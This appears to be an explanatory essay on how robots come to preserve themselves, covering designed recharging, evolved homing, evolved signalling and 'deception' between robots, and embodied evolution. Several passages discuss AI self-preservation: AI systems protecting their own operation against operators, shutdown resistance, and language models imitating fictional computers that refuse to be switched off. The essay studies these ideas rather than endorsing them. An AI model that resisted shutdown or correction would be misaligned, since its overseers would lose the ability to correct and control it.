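# Robots that learn or evolve to survive, and what they show about self-preservation in machines

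## What survival means for a robot, and how designers build it in

Self-preservation in a machine means behaviour that keeps it running, such as finding power, avoiding damage and keeping its parts from overheating. Engineers have tried to build such behaviour into robots since the late 1940s. From the 1990s on, researchers also let it emerge by evolving robots' control programs or training them by trial and error, and some of these robots showed goal-directed behaviour that nobody had specified. Some researchers infer that capable AI systems may come to protect their own operation, even against the people who run them. How far that inference holds depends a good deal on how a machine acquired its protective behaviour. This behaviour is easiest to understand in machines whose designers built it in by hand.

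### What a robot needs in order to last

A robot stops working when its battery empties, when something breaks, or when a part gets too hot or too cold to function. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines), used the term "essential variables" for the quantities that survival depends on. Di Paolo (2006), in lecture slides from the University of Sussex, defines them for living things as a closely related set of physiological variables strongly linked to survival, such as body temperature, sugar level and oxygen intake. An organism risks disintegration if these variables leave their limits. A robot has fewer essential variables, and battery charge is usually the most important.

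Ashby also defined survival exactly. In the chapter on regulation in biological systems in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he considers a mouse under threat. The mouse is alive in states M₁ to Mₖ, and C represents the effect of the threat, which turns each state into another. The mouse survives if C(M₁) through C(Mₖ) all fall within the original set. Survival, on this account, is the stability of a set of states and requires neither fear nor a wish to go on living. A stone also meets this definition, so the interesting cases are machines that must act to stay within the set.

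Ashby built the homeostat in the 1940s to show how that could work. It had four connected units, each with a pivoting magnet that responded to currents from the others. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Homeostat*, when an experimenter's disturbance pushed a critical value outside its limits, the machine changed its internal connections one step at a time until it reached an arrangement that kept the value within limits. Ashby chose the limits, and exceeding them did the machine no harm. He also speculated about a mobile version that would seek out bright light, and Battle (2015), in *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom*, explored the idea in a physical robot.

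How long a robot lasts is also a separate matter from how well it does its job. *Energy as a Common Currency for Understanding Embodied Evolution* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) criticizes robotics researchers for mostly scoring robots on tasks, and proposes that they also report how long a robot keeps going on an energy budget. Two robot arms may get the same task score by reaching the same number of targets, even though the heavier one drains its reserve faster. But hardly anyone wants a robot that only lasts. Brooks, the MIT roboticist whose group set out to build robots that run unattended for long periods, also wanted them to do something useful for the people who had wanted them built. Such a robot has to divide its time between working and keeping its battery charged.

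### Two loops that can produce a robot that recharges

A small wheeled robot might work in a storeroom, carrying boxes from a shelf to the door. It runs on a battery, and there is a charger in the corner. Its controller is the program or neural network that turns sensor readings into motor commands.

An experimenter who wants to evolve that controller starts with a population of random genomes, which are lists of numbers. A computer builds a controller from each genome and gives it a trial in the storeroom. The experimenter writes a fitness function to score each trial, perhaps by counting the boxes delivered. The computer then copies the genomes with the best scores, making a few random changes (mutations), and uses the copies in the next round. After many rounds, the population contains controllers that deliver a lot of boxes. Since a robot with a flat battery delivers none, some of those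 controllers may also steer to the charger. The experimenter can also drop the score and let a genome spread only if the robot carrying it survives long enough to pass it on.

Reinforcement learning adjusts a single controller during its lifetime. The controller reads the sensors, picks an action and receives a numerical reward, such as one point per box. The learning algorithm then makes actions that led to more total reward more likely. Early on, the robot often runs out of charge and stops earning points. If it reaches the charger by chance often enough, the algorithm can connect docking at low charge with the boxes that come afterwards.

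Neither loop requires anyone to write an instruction to recharge.

### Five routes to the same behaviour

Suppose the storeroom robot now stops work when its charge is low, drives to the corner and docks. An onlooker learns little from watching this, because at least five different histories could have produced the behavior.

In the simplest case, an engineer writes a rule that sends the robot to its charger when its battery falls below 20 per cent. This is designed self-preservation. The rule is in place before the robot first moves, and if someone deletes it, the robot stops docking.

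Self-preservation can also arise through selection, without such a rule. Some genomes happened to produce robots that veered towards the charger, those robots lasted longer or were copied more often, and the habit spread. If selection produced the habit, docking should become more common over the generations, but it should not spread in a rerun where the battery never empties. In an aphorism archived by the Cybernetics Society, Ashby defined the goals of a species as what natural selection has driven it to, which fairly describes an evolved robot's goals too.

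The two kinds of self-preservation that are hardest to tell apart both come from training. If the reward function gives points for charge directly, the result is rewarded self-preservation. (A homeostatic reward, which gives points for bringing essential variables closer to target values, is one version.) If it gives points only for delivering boxes, and the robot docks because it can't deliver any with a flat battery, the result is instrumental self-preservation, which serves another goal that the robot could not reach if it stopped running. Reading the reward function is a good start. The next step is to change how much staying charged helps the job, for example by ending the job with the next box or having a second robot take over. A robot that docks only to deliver boxes, and that can predict consequences, should then let its battery run down, while a robot rewarded for charge should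 keep docking. A simple trained controller may also keep docking, because docking used to help and nothing has since corrected it, so testing one requires retraining it under the new conditions.

Imitated self-preservation arises only in controllers that contain a model trained on human text, such as a language model. That text is full of people who do not want to die and fictional computers that refuse to be switched off. A model steering the robot might protest at a low battery because characters in such stories do. Varying the wording of the model's instructions can test for this. If the protest is stronger when the instructions cast the model as a character in a drama than when they describe it as a piece of warehouse equipment, and the consequences for the boxes are the same in both cases, imitation is the more likely source.

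The routes can mix. Evolution can produce a robot that learns, and an engineer who rewards a robot for keeping its battery charged is still designing its behaviour, though indirectly. All these tests also require access to the program, the reward, the training text or the ancestry, because watching the robot is not enough. Pfeifer and Scheier argue in their textbook *Understanding Intelligence* that behaviour comes from the interaction between an agent and its environment, so an observer cannot reduce it to a mechanism inside the agent. The history of hand-built robots supports this.

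### The tortoises and their hutch

In December 1949 William Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist at the Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol, showed the press two small three-wheeled robots named Elmer and Elsie, which he called tortoises. Walter (1953), in *The Design of M. Speculatrix*, counted just six working elements in each. The two receptors were a photoelectric cell that turned with the front wheel and a switch that closed when the shell bumped into something. Two valves (vacuum tubes) served as nerve cells. One motor drove the robot and another steered it.

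In *The first biologically inspired robots*, Holland (2003) used the Institute's archives to work out how these parts produced behaviour. In the dark, the steering motor turned the front wheel continuously while the driving motor ran at half speed, so the tortoise looped around the room. When the photocell detected moderate light, the steering stopped and the driving motor went to full speed, and the tortoise moved roughly towards the light. Very bright light started the steering again, and the tortoise swerved away. If the shell touched an obstacle, the switch fed the amplifier's output back into its input. The circuit then oscillated about once a second, which made the tortoise alternately push and turn until it was clear. During this time it did not respond to light.

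Walter intended the same circuit to make the tortoises recharge themselves. He put a charger and a 20-watt lamp inside a hutch. A tortoise with a fresh battery swerved away because the lamp was too bright for it. As the battery ran down, the valves amplified less, the lamp no longer set off the swerve, and the tortoise drove in. The charger then stopped it from moving until the battery was full, when the lamp became too bright again and the tortoise left. Walter proposed to produce hunger, or something that looked like it, from this drop in amplification, without a battery gauge or a rule about charging.

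Holland found no evidence that a tortoise ever completed the cycle with full success, although popular accounts, among them Carnegie Mellon University's *Grey Walter Tortoise, Elsie*, report that the tortoises did. Photographs show Elsie entering the hutch, but that only demonstrates attraction to a lamp. A BBC newsreel shows her heading straight for the hutch, but Holland thinks someone had almost certainly disabled the steering for the shot. Walter admitted that most of the creatures, left to themselves, would "perish by the wayside". The lamp eventually set the first hutch on fire, and nobody fitted a charging system to the second.

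According to *Grey Walter's Tortoises* (2015), a page on David Buckley's robot history site, neither a restored tortoise nor the modern replicas have shown the change in response at low charge, though finer adjustment might bring it out. The page also reprints a different explanation from 1951 by K. H. Fletcher, who thought a weak battery might fail to turn the steering motor, so that the tortoise would enter the hutch because it could no longer turn away.

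People still saw purpose in the tortoises' behavior. A newspaper promised toys that would "feed themselves". A commentary from the Institute on a photograph of Elmer and Elsie near the lighted hutch describes a cooperative society collapsing into ruthless competition for nourishment. According to Holland, both tortoises carried candles so the camera could trace their paths, and each was probably responding, at least partly, to the other's candle.

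### Robots that had to compete for power

Around 1990, Luc Steels, an AI researcher in Brussels who has since warned about evolving AI, and the Oxford ethologist David McFarland set out to rebuild Walter's experiment with digital electronics and Lego. Their robots could slide into a charging station with a light on top. Steels (2003) recalls in *Intelligence with Representation* that once this worked, it raised an awkward question, because a robot that could run indefinitely on the charger had no reason to leave it.

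So the two men gave their robots competitors for power. They placed boxes around the arena, each containing a lamp that drew on the same supply as the charging station. Steels called the lamps parasites in a text for Ars Electronica (1995). When all the lamps were fully on, too little power remained for the robots. A robot could dim a lamp by pushing repeatedly against its box, but the lamp slowly brightened again, so the robots had to keep dimming them.

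Steels (1994), in *A case study in the behavior-oriented design of autonomous agents*, describes the controller. It consisted of six simple behaviour systems: forward movement, two kinds of obstacle avoidance, attraction to the blue light of the charger, attraction to the yellow light of the boxes, and halting while current flowed. All six ran at the same time. Each added its own contribution to the speeds of the left and right motors, and no central module picked a winner. The pull towards the charger, for example, went roughly like this:

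change in right motor speed = k × (blue light on the left − blue light on the right) × energy debt

The left motor received the opposite change. Energy debt is how far the battery has run down, and k is a constant. When there was more blue light on its left, the robot sped up its right wheel and turned left, and it turned harder the emptier its battery was. A second internal quantity rose when the robot still needed energy but the station had little to supply, which strengthened the pull towards the boxes.

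These sums produced a good deal of sensible behaviour that nobody had programmed. The light drew the robot towards the station, where it usually hit the side. Obstacle avoidance backed it off, the light drew it in again, and after one or two tries it sat between the walls, charging. As the battery filled, less current flowed, the halting influence weakened, and forward movement carried the robot out. If the lamps drained the station first, the current also fell and the robot left early. By then the boxes were attracting it.

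Two robots together looked even more purposeful. One charged while the other dimmed lamps, and observers who did not know the design took this for cooperation, though Steels had not programmed any. He had planned the ecosystem so that a lone robot could not survive, but he reports that the finished system worked with one robot as well as with two, which weakens any claim that the robots needed each other.

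Steels then let the robots adjust how hard they worked. A robot with a full battery and energy to spare in the station reduced its "work" parameter a little, and a robot that could not get enough charge raised it. Sometimes two robots settled on equal shares, and sometimes one ended up doing twice the work of the other, although none of the designed rules specified an unequal split. The split arises through a feedback loop. If robot A happens to work slightly less, B finds less energy at the station and works more, so A finds more energy and works less again. The imbalance is limited because if B runs flat, A soon does too.

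*Discovering the competitors*, a 1996 paper, goes further in a model of the same kind of ecosystem. Its abstract describes a robot that has to discover for itself that it must fight the competitors to stay viable, and a mechanism that generates and tests variations in the robot's control processes.

### Trading work against refuelling

McFarland came to this subject through the study of animals, which also have to divide their time between feeding and other activities. McFarland and Spier (1997), in *Basic cycles, utility and opportunism in self-sufficient robots*, treat a robot's life as a repeating cycle of working, finding fuel and refuelling, in which the robot has to choose when to stop working and look for fuel.

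A robot that leaves for its charger too early loses working time. In an invented example, the storeroom robot has a 100 watt-hour battery and uses 20 watts whether working or driving. The charger is a quarter of an hour away, so each trip uses 5 watt-hours, and it fills the battery at a net 50 watts. If the robot sets off with 10 watt-hours left, it works for 4.25 hours in every 6.65-hour cycle, or 64 per cent of the time. If it sets off with 50 left, the share drops to 58 per cent. With 80 left, it drops to 43 per cent, because the robot spends much of its time driving to and from the charger.

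The first policy delivers the most boxes as long as nothing goes wrong. The robot reaches the charger with 5 watt-hours left, so one detour as long as the trip would leave it stranded. A robot that sets off at half charge spends about six percentage points less of its time working, but arrives with nine times the reserve. Which policy is better depends on the consequences of being stranded, since someone can carry the robot to the charger in a storeroom but not on Mars.

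Steels accepted that such models of cost and utility could define the best behaviour, but thought it impossible in practice to calculate the settings beforehand, because batteries vary and no one knows in advance how long a robot will take to find the station from a given spot. He therefore made the work parameter adjustable. He also wanted robots to be opportunistic. A robot on its way to recharge might still push a box it passed, which a rigid plan would rule out.

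### Docking, safe mode and the off switch

A robot vacuum cleaner monitors its battery and drives back to its dock when the charge gets low. Fisher, in *Is your robot afraid of dying (and why you should care)?*, sees no panic in his, "just a simple pragmatic return to its recharging station". Spacecraft protect themselves more elaborately. When onboard software detects a serious fault, it can put the craft into safe mode, in which the craft stops its normal work, shuts down nonessential equipment, turns its solar panels towards the Sun and waits for people on the ground to decide what to do next.

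These designs normally do nothing to prevent the robot from being switched off, because a designed controller protects only the quantities it senses. Steels's controller receives battery charge as a number, and Walter's circuit was meant to register falling charge as a loss of amplification. Walter's tortoise also had an on-off lever at the back, but the lever's position had no effect on the circuit until someone switched it off, which cut the current the circuit needed to respond. Engineers can write exceptions, such as a desktop computer that delays its own power-off to finish saving files. This is shutdown resistance in the literal sense, but the delay serves the user, who can override it by holding down the power button.

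Fisher, a computer scientist at Edinburgh, thinks designers should build self-preservation into advanced machines and limit it at the same time. A robot without any would wreck itself through collisions and overheating and would never go for repairs, which wastes money and knowledge. A robot prepared to do anything to survive is the premise of a good many films. His proposal is to have the machine weigh three costs of each possible action:

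κ₁ × (harm to people's health) + κ₂ × (harm to people's well-being) + κ₃ × (damage to the machine's own mind)

The machine should avoid actions that make the total worse. Its body counts for little, since a backup can go into a new one, and with suitable weights it would not normally sacrifice a human life to survive. Fisher acknowledges that making the terms precise would take long and complex work. He also notes that errors in software or reasoning could disable the conditions in Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot must protect itself unless this conflicts with human safety or human orders. Such errors could also affect Fisher's weights. Anyone with a circuit diagram can find the part of a robot tortoise that was meant to send it home, but Fisher expects truly intelligent machines to be too complex for their makers to predict or understand. A limit on self-preservation would then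 have to work inside a system that nobody can inspect in this way.

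## Robots evolved against a score set by people

In the early 1990s most researchers who evolved robot controllers worked in simulation. Dario Floreano and Francesco Mondada, at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, used a physical robot because they doubted that a simulation could capture friction, wear and changing light. They first evolved controllers to drive the robot around a corridor without hitting the walls, a task unrelated to survival, and then gave the robot a battery.

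### Driving without collisions

Their robot, the Khepera, is a disc 55 mm across that weighs 70 grams. It has two wheels, which turn in either direction, and eight infrared sensors, six on one side and two on the other, that detect objects within 4 or 5 cm. An overhead cable supplied power and linked the robot to a workstation, which ran the neural network and the evolutionary algorithm. The workstation tested every genome in the population on this one robot, in turn. It loaded the network built from one genome, scored it, spun the wheels at random for five seconds to move the robot somewhere else, and loaded the next.

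Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, reported the corridor experiment. At each step, a robot earned

V × (1 − √Δv) × (1 − i)

where V is the average speed of the wheels, Δv is the difference between their two speeds, and i is the reading of whichever proximity sensor is most active. All three run from 0 to 1. Floreano (1997), in *Evolutionary Mobile Robotics*, explains why the score needs every term. Without V, a robot could stand still in the open and earn the maximum. Without the middle term it could spin on the spot, and without the last it could drive straight into a wall.

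With 80 genomes per generation, the best robots drove smooth laps by about the 50th generation. They had also developed two habits that the score did not specify. They kept the side with six sensors in front, although the score rewarded both directions equally, because robots that drove the other way got stuck in corners they could not detect. They also stayed below top speed, although the score rewarded speed. The original account gives their cruising speed as about three quarters of the maximum, while the later *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) gives it as half. The sensors refreshed only about three times a second, so a faster robot could reach a wall before detecting it. When the researchers forced the robots to go faster, they crashed more.

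### The homing experiment

*Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot* (Floreano and Mondada, 1996) describes the next experiment. The researchers put the Khepera in a walled arena of 40 by 45 cm. A black patch on the floor in one corner represented a charger, and a tower of small lamps above it was the only light in the room. The computer simulated the battery. A full charge lasted 50 steps of 380 milliseconds each, or about 20 seconds, and driving onto the patch refilled it instantly. The robot's real battery ran for 40 minutes and took another 30 to charge, and the researchers calculated that evolution with it would have taken about six years.

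The controller's twelve inputs were the eight proximity sensors, two light sensors, a floor-brightness sensor under the body, and the battery level. These fed five hidden units, which fed two motor units. The network was recurrent, meaning that the hidden units also received their own activity from the previous step, so the same sensor readings could produce different movements depending on what the robot had just done. The genome held 102 numbers, one for each connection strength and threshold, and these stayed fixed throughout the robot's life.

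Floreano and Mondada simplified the score to V × (1 − i) per step. The first factor rewards turning the wheels, and the second rewards keeping away from walls. They dropped the term for driving straight, so a robot could score reasonably well by spinning in the middle of the floor. A robot scored nothing while it was on the patch.

Each generation had 100 genomes. The computer copied them in proportion to their scaled scores, mutated the copies, and sometimes swapped segments between pairs. The run lasted 240 generations, or ten days, and the researchers entered the room only to replace blown bulbs.

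By the end, the best robot roamed the arena at nearly full speed and turned away at the walls. It came back to the patch with about a tenth of its charge left, enough for about five more steps, then turned around and drove straight out. A second run with different starting weights performed comparably after 150 generations.

### Why recharging paid

Floreano writes that neither the fitness function nor the controller contained explicit knowledge of the charger or its location. That is true, but the way the points added up still made charging valuable. A robot's total was

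(1/150) × the sum of V × (1 − i) over every step it lived, leaving out steps on the patch

Each robot could live for at most 150 steps before the computer moved on to the next genome. A robot that never recharged lived only 50 steps, so even if it performed perfectly, it could get no more than a third of the maximum score.

Two invented robots show how the score worked. The first spins in the open and scores 0.9 per step, but its battery runs out after 50 steps, so its total is 45/150, or 0.30. The second drives around and scores only 0.6 per step, but it recharges in time and lasts all 150 steps, ten of them on the patch, where it scores nothing. Its total is 84/150, or 0.56, so the computer makes more copies of its genome. If the researchers had divided by the number of steps each robot lived, the first robot would have scored 0.90 against 0.56, and selection would have favoured it even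 though its battery ran out. A robot parked on the patch would last all 150 steps and score zero, because staying alive raised the score only by giving a robot more time to drive.

The patch covered roughly 3 per cent of the floor, so a robot that wandered widely had some chance of crossing it by accident, and a single crossing could give it as many as 50 more steps in which to score. These accidental crossings gave evolution a starting point, and selection could then favour anything that made crossings more frequent or better timed. In the last 90 generations or so, the best robots lived longer and spent less time on the patch.

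Floreano and Mondada's robots showed selected self-preservation, because genomes that produced recharging robots left more copies. The two researchers describe homing as a sub-goal that the agent itself created to maximize the score, which suggests instrumental self-preservation. But the robot had no access to its score, which the workstation kept and used only after the robot's life had ended, so it did not recharge in order to earn points. A score can also reward energy directly. In *Microcosmos* (2026), an evolutionary algorithm trains simulated swimmers on the distance they travel plus the energy they collect, so a swimmer that seeks energy is doing what its designers chose to reward.

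### Inside the evolved controller

To learn how the best robot timed its return, Floreano and Mondada tracked its position with a laser while recording the network's activity. They started it from four places equally far from the charger. The robot avoided the charger every time when its battery was full, but drove straight there when it had only six steps of charge left. Walter had hoped to get this change of response from his tortoises, and Floreano and Mondada could measure it in their robot.

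They also switched off the lamps. The robot still turned at the walls, but it never found the charging patch and spent its last 18 steps circling in the middle of the arena. In normal conditions, a robot began to head for the patch at roughly that point, with about a third of its charge left.

One of the five hidden units seemed to control the switch. Its activity stayed low until the battery reached that level, then rose until the robot arrived at the charging corner. The researchers then held the recurrent signals at their average and plotted the unit's activity with the robot placed at regularly spaced points. The plots formed orderly contours, which lined up around the charging corner when the robot faced away from the light. When it faced the light, the pattern changed and included a kind of gateway where the robot usually came in. The researchers called this an internal map and compared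 it, in function only, with the cells in a rat's hippocampus that fire when the rat is in a particular place.

"Map" may be too strong a word. The light sensors give different readings at different places and headings, so any unit that receives those readings will vary in an orderly way across the floor. When the researchers cut all the recurrent connections, the robot could not navigate properly. This is better evidence, because it shows that the robot's behaviour depended on its recent past as well as its current readings. But such dependence is not the same as a stored record of where the charger is, and the robot could not find the charger with the lamps off. A more direct test would be to disable the one hidden unit and see whether the robot still returned to the charger.

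### Moving the light

In *Evolutionary Re-Adaptation of Neurocontrollers in Changing Environments*, Floreano altered the arena after evolution had finished. First he disabled the charger. The robot arrived with a low battery, got no charge, and kept moving about on the charging patch until its battery ran out. Then he restored the charger and moved the light to another corner. The robot drove to the light and circled there, more widely than before, until its energy ran out, although the working charger was less than half a metre away in its old place.

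So the robot had evolved to respond to light when its charge was low, which kept it running only as long as the light marked the charger. It showed no sign that it could detect the failure and try something else. An observer who saw it only in the original arena could easily conclude that it had a more general aim of staying alive.

A robot that learns during its own lifetime can be misled in the same way. *Emergent Control of Ant Learning Walks in a Mobile Robot* (2026) describes one that makes exploratory walks around a "nest" and later finds its way back by sight. When the researchers shifted nearby cylinders, the robot's search shifted in the same direction. But when they removed the cylinders, it still searched close to the true nest, apparently guided by trees and buildings, whereas Floreano's robot had only one landmark.

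The Khepera population could adjust to a change in the light's position, although an individual robot could not. Floreano restarted evolution from generation 240 with the light moved to each of the other three corners. In the slowest cases, it took about 20 generations to produce a robot as good as the original champion, less than a tenth of the length of the first run. He thought the population still contained robots that had performed less well in the old arena but suited the new one. When he returned one of these populations to the original arena, performance dropped only slightly, so the earlier solution had survived in some of the genomes. He doubted that the population could keep adjusting indefinitely, because each round of selection reduces its genetic variety.

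### Robots that signal near food

A robot alone in an arena competes with others only when the computer compares their scores afterwards. In the next experiments, the robots shared an arena and got in one another's way.

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, simulated colonies of ten robots in a square arena three metres across, with a "food" source and a "poison" source that both glowed red. A robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper disc under each source, which was grey for food and black for poison. For every 50 milliseconds it spent at a source, it gained a point if the source was food and lost one if it was poison. Only eight robots fitted around the food at once, and they sometimes pushed each other away. Each robot could also switch on a blue light that the others could see, without losing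 points.

"Food" and "poison" are only names for places where a robot's score goes up or down. These robots could not starve, so the experiment selected for success in competing for a crowded resource.

The researchers varied whether the ten robots in a colony were clones or unrelated, and whether the computer copied the best individuals or robots from the best colonies. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times, starting from random genomes and evolving 100 colonies for 500 generations. They also ran controls with the blue lights disabled and later confirmed on physical robots that the evolved controllers behaved as they had in simulation.

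When the robots were clones and the best colonies supplied the next generation, useful signals evolved. In 12 of the 20 runs, the robots lit up near food and were drawn to blue light. In the other eight they lit up near poison, and in seven of those they avoided blue light. Signalling near food worked better, averaging a performance score of about 260 against 197. Even so, no population in this group switched systems in the last 200 generations. A robot that changed only its signal, or only its response, would have done worse until the others changed too.

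Unrelated robots under individual selection tended to light up far from the food in all 20 runs, and in 17 of them the other robots were still attracted to blue light. Their colonies did worse than colonies with no lights. Floreano and colleagues suggest that early robots flashed at random, and since robots gathered at the food, most of the blue light came from there. Approaching blue light would have raised a robot's score, so the attraction spread. After that, a robot that flashed elsewhere could draw rivals away from the food. The attraction weakened over the last 200 generations, which fits this account.

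### Withholding information, and what "deception" means

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, tested the first part of that explanation. They again used groups of ten unrelated robots and copied the best individuals, but in one version they forced every robot to flash at random, half the time. Blue light still became a guide to food because robots gathered at the food, and from about the tenth generation the robots were significantly attracted to the light.

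To measure how much the light gave away, the researchers divided each robot's view into four quarters, ranked them by the amount of blue light, and recorded how often the food lay in each rank. If those shares are p₁ to p₄, the uncertainty about the food is H = −Σ p ln p, and the information is

I = (ln 4 − H) / ln 4

I is 0 if the food is equally likely to be in any rank, and 1 if it is always in the same one. For example, I would be 0.12 if the food were in the brightest quarter 52 per cent of the time and in each of the other three quarters 16 per cent of the time.

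When the researchers let flashing evolve, information peaked at 0.12 in generation 16 and then fell, as robots increasingly kept dark near food. It never reached zero. In the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent of robots never lit up near food, but 11.2 per cent did so more than half the time. Mitri and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop. As blue light became a poorer guide to food, robots responded to it less, so lighting up near food attracted fewer rivals and did the robot less harm. Selection against it weakened, and mutation kept reintroducing it. Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, studied the same subject using evolved e-pucks, another kind of small wheeled robot.

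The press reported the 2009 result under headlines such as National Geographic's *Robots evolve to deceive one another*. Keeping their lights off near food is better described as withholding information. The misleading flashes of 2007 come closer to deception in the sense biologists use for animal signals. The receiver responds in a way that usually helped it in the past but now harms it, and the signal spreads because the sender benefits. None of this requires a belief or an intention. The 2007 controller had 30 connections running directly from inputs to outputs, and its only memory was a fading trace of its last contact with food or poison. It could not represent what another robot would conclude from a flash. A system that can model its audience might mislead in a stronger sense, and these experiments do not rule that out.

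### Giving points to relatives

Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, asked when a robot would evolve to give up points for others. The biologist W. D. Hamilton had proposed in 1964 that helping spreads when

r × b > c

where c is the cost to the helper, b the benefit to those it helps, and r their genetic relatedness. Biologists find this hard to test with numbers because they can rarely measure the costs and benefits in living animals. Waibel and colleagues could set them.

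The researchers simulated groups of eight tiny robots pushing eight food items towards a white wall. When a robot delivered an item, one output of its network determined whether it kept the reward of c points or shared it. If it shared, it got nothing and the other seven split b points equally. The researchers filled the groups with different mixtures of clones to produce five levels of relatedness, from 0 to 1. They tested each level with five ratios of c to b and evolved each combination 20 times, with 200 groups over 500 generations.

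If keeping an item is worth 1 point and sharing it is worth 4 to the rest of the group, Hamilton's rule predicts that sharing will spread when relatedness (r) is above 0.25, the ratio of the sharer's cost to the group's benefit (c/b). At every ratio tested, sharing became common in the simulated populations when r was greater than c/b and rare when it was smaller. When the two were equal, the level of sharing drifted and differed widely between populations. The rule held even though many single mutations had large effects and genes often altered one another's effects, both of which break its usual assumptions. However, the researchers had made costs and benefits simply add up, which they often do not do in nature.

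*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* (2016) reports a similar result in a simpler case. Robots paired with clones of themselves evolved to help, while robots paired with strangers helped less often than they would have by chance.

These results complicate the idea that selection makes machines protect themselves. Selection favours whatever gets a genome copied, so if other machines carry copies of the same genome, it can favour a machine that gives something up to help them. In Waibel's arena, a robot gave up only points. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* (2025), a review, extends the argument to survival and learned behaviour, noting that robots can reduce their own chance of survival to help others with which they share information.

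### What follows when people choose the score and the arena

Floreano concluded from the homing experiment that complex behaviour does not need a complex score if the environment is rich enough. But people built that environment. They put the only light in the room above the charger, gave the robot sensors for light, floor colour and battery level, and let it live up to three times as long as one charge lasted. Without some of these choices, homing might never have appeared. When Floreano and Mondada added small obstacles from the start, the robots did not learn to reach the charger regularly. When they added the obstacles later, to robots that could already recharge, the best ones still reached it from only a few starting positions after almost 1,000 hours.

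Robots can also lose protective behaviour when it no longer improves their score. Floreano and Keller describe an experiment in which predator robots evolved alongside faster prey robots. Prey were scored on how long they avoided capture, and predators on how quickly they made contact. At one stage the predators became so good at catching prey that they lost the ability to avoid walls, because a chase usually ended before they hit one. The prey then evolved a new way of escaping, and neither side settled on a lasting strategy.

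The method is good at isolating causes because researchers can rerun evolution with a single change, such as the relatedness of a group, and compare the results. The basic procedure is still in use. *On the Cost of Evolving Task Specialization in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) evolved the network weights of foraging robots with a population of 100 over 100 generations. But these experiments cannot show how often machines in general will come to preserve themselves, because their designers had already set up rewards for certain behaviour.

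They provide even less evidence about resistance to being switched off. The computer ended every homing robot's life after 150 steps, however full its battery. The robot had no sensor for the number of steps left, and no movement could postpone the end, so selection could not favor resisting it. Robots could, however, keep their batteries from running out by recharging, and those that did left more copies. Floreano and Mondada acknowledged that they had kept a "vague global performance criterion", and suggested repeating the experiment without one and copying the robots that lived longest.

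## Robots that reproduce only if they survive

Copying the robots that lived longest, as Floreano and Mondada suggested, still requires a computer to compare the robots and choose among their genomes. A group of robots doesn't need that computer if each robot carries its own genome and passes it directly to others. A genome then persists only if its carriers keep running and come close enough to other robots to pass it on.

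### Evolution inside the group

In *Embodied Evolution*, Watson, Ficici and Pollack (2002) used a population of physical robots that reproduced with one another while performing their task. Robots cannot build new robots, so they reproduced by using genetic material from one robot to change the controller of another. Watson and colleagues reported that the evolved controllers outperformed a hand-designed one in a simple application.

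Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto (2018), in *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics*, reviewed the work that followed. They define embodied evolution as evolution in which no central authority picks the parents, controllers change while the robots work, and at least two robots act and evolve in the same environment. Each robot senses and acts, exchanges genomes with robots it meets, and from time to time replaces its genome with an altered version of what it has received.

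In the early versions, each robot calculated its own score. But a robot's behaviour also affects how many others it meets, so a genome can spread by bringing its robot into contact with others, even if the robot does its job badly. The next algorithm dropped the score, so selection depended only on how well genomes spread through these meetings.

### mEDEA, line by line

Bredeche, Montanier and colleagues, in *Environment-driven Distributed Evolutionary Adaptation in a Population of Autonomous Robotic Agents*, call their algorithm mEDEA, short for "minimal" environment-driven distributed evolutionary adaptation. Every robot starts with a random genome and then repeats the same steps:

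1. Build the controller from the current genome.
2. For a lifetime of 400 time steps, drive around and broadcast the genome to any robot within a short range. A robot that has run out of energy does neither.
3. Meanwhile, store the genomes that arrive from other robots.
4. At the end of the lifetime, delete the current genome.
5. If the store contains any genomes, pick one at random, change its numbers slightly and use it for the next lifetime. If the store is empty, stay still until a genome arrives from a passing robot.
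6. Empty the store and start again.

No step measures how well the robot did, and step 5 picks a genome at random. Selection happens earlier, because some genomes get into more stores than others.

In an invented example, half of a large group of robots carries genome A, which makes a robot travel widely and reach six others in a lifetime. The other half carries genome B, which makes a robot reach only two. Six of every eight stored genomes are then copies of A, so random selection gives A three quarters of the robots in the next lifetime. If the contact rates stay the same, A has 90 per cent of the robots after two lifetimes and 96 per cent after three.

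If a robot with genome A runs out of energy halfway through its lifetime, it stops broadcasting and might reach three other robots instead of six. A genome that steers its robot to food therefore spreads further, which makes seeking food a case of selected self-preservation. But a robot that stayed beside its food for its whole lifetime and met no other robots would lose its genome at step 4 without leaving a copy.

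The selection disappears if every robot receives a genome from every other robot, because each genome then has an equal chance of being picked. To prevent this, at least one robot must fail to receive a genome from at least one of the others.

### What evolved without a score

Bredeche and colleagues first ran mEDEA on 100 simulated robots for 75 generations in an arena where the robots did not need energy. They then introduced an energy requirement without signaling the change to the robots. Each robot now used one unit of energy per step, could store 400, and gained 100 from each food item. Food grew back more slowly when more robots were active, so the arena could not support all 100 robots.

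The number of active robots fell after the change and then recovered quickly. The whole population died out in three of 100 runs. The survivors travelled long distances, which kept them from getting stuck where there was no longer any food. Under some conditions, they also drove towards food they detected. On average, they gathered about as much energy as they used. Bredeche and colleagues suggest that gathering more would have left them less time to meet other robots.

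Without a score, it is hard to tell whether later genomes were better. To test this, the researchers took one genome from each of ten generations and copied each into ten robots. They then switched off mutation and ran the algorithm for another 100 generations. Over more than 1,000 of these contests, later genomes generally took over more robots than early ones.

In these simulations, a genome lost its carrier when the robot ran out of energy, but the group never lost the robot permanently. At the end of each generation, the simulator gave every halted robot enough energy for slightly more than one lifetime, and the robot then waited for a new genome.

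Another experiment removed energy and added a "sun", an object whose direction and distance the robots could sense. Every 50 generations, the sun moved to the opposite end of the arena. In populations of 50 or more, 85 per cent of the runs that the researchers examined ended with all the robots heading for the sun. Genomes that steered towards it spread because it gave the robots a place to meet, although going there did nothing to keep a robot running.

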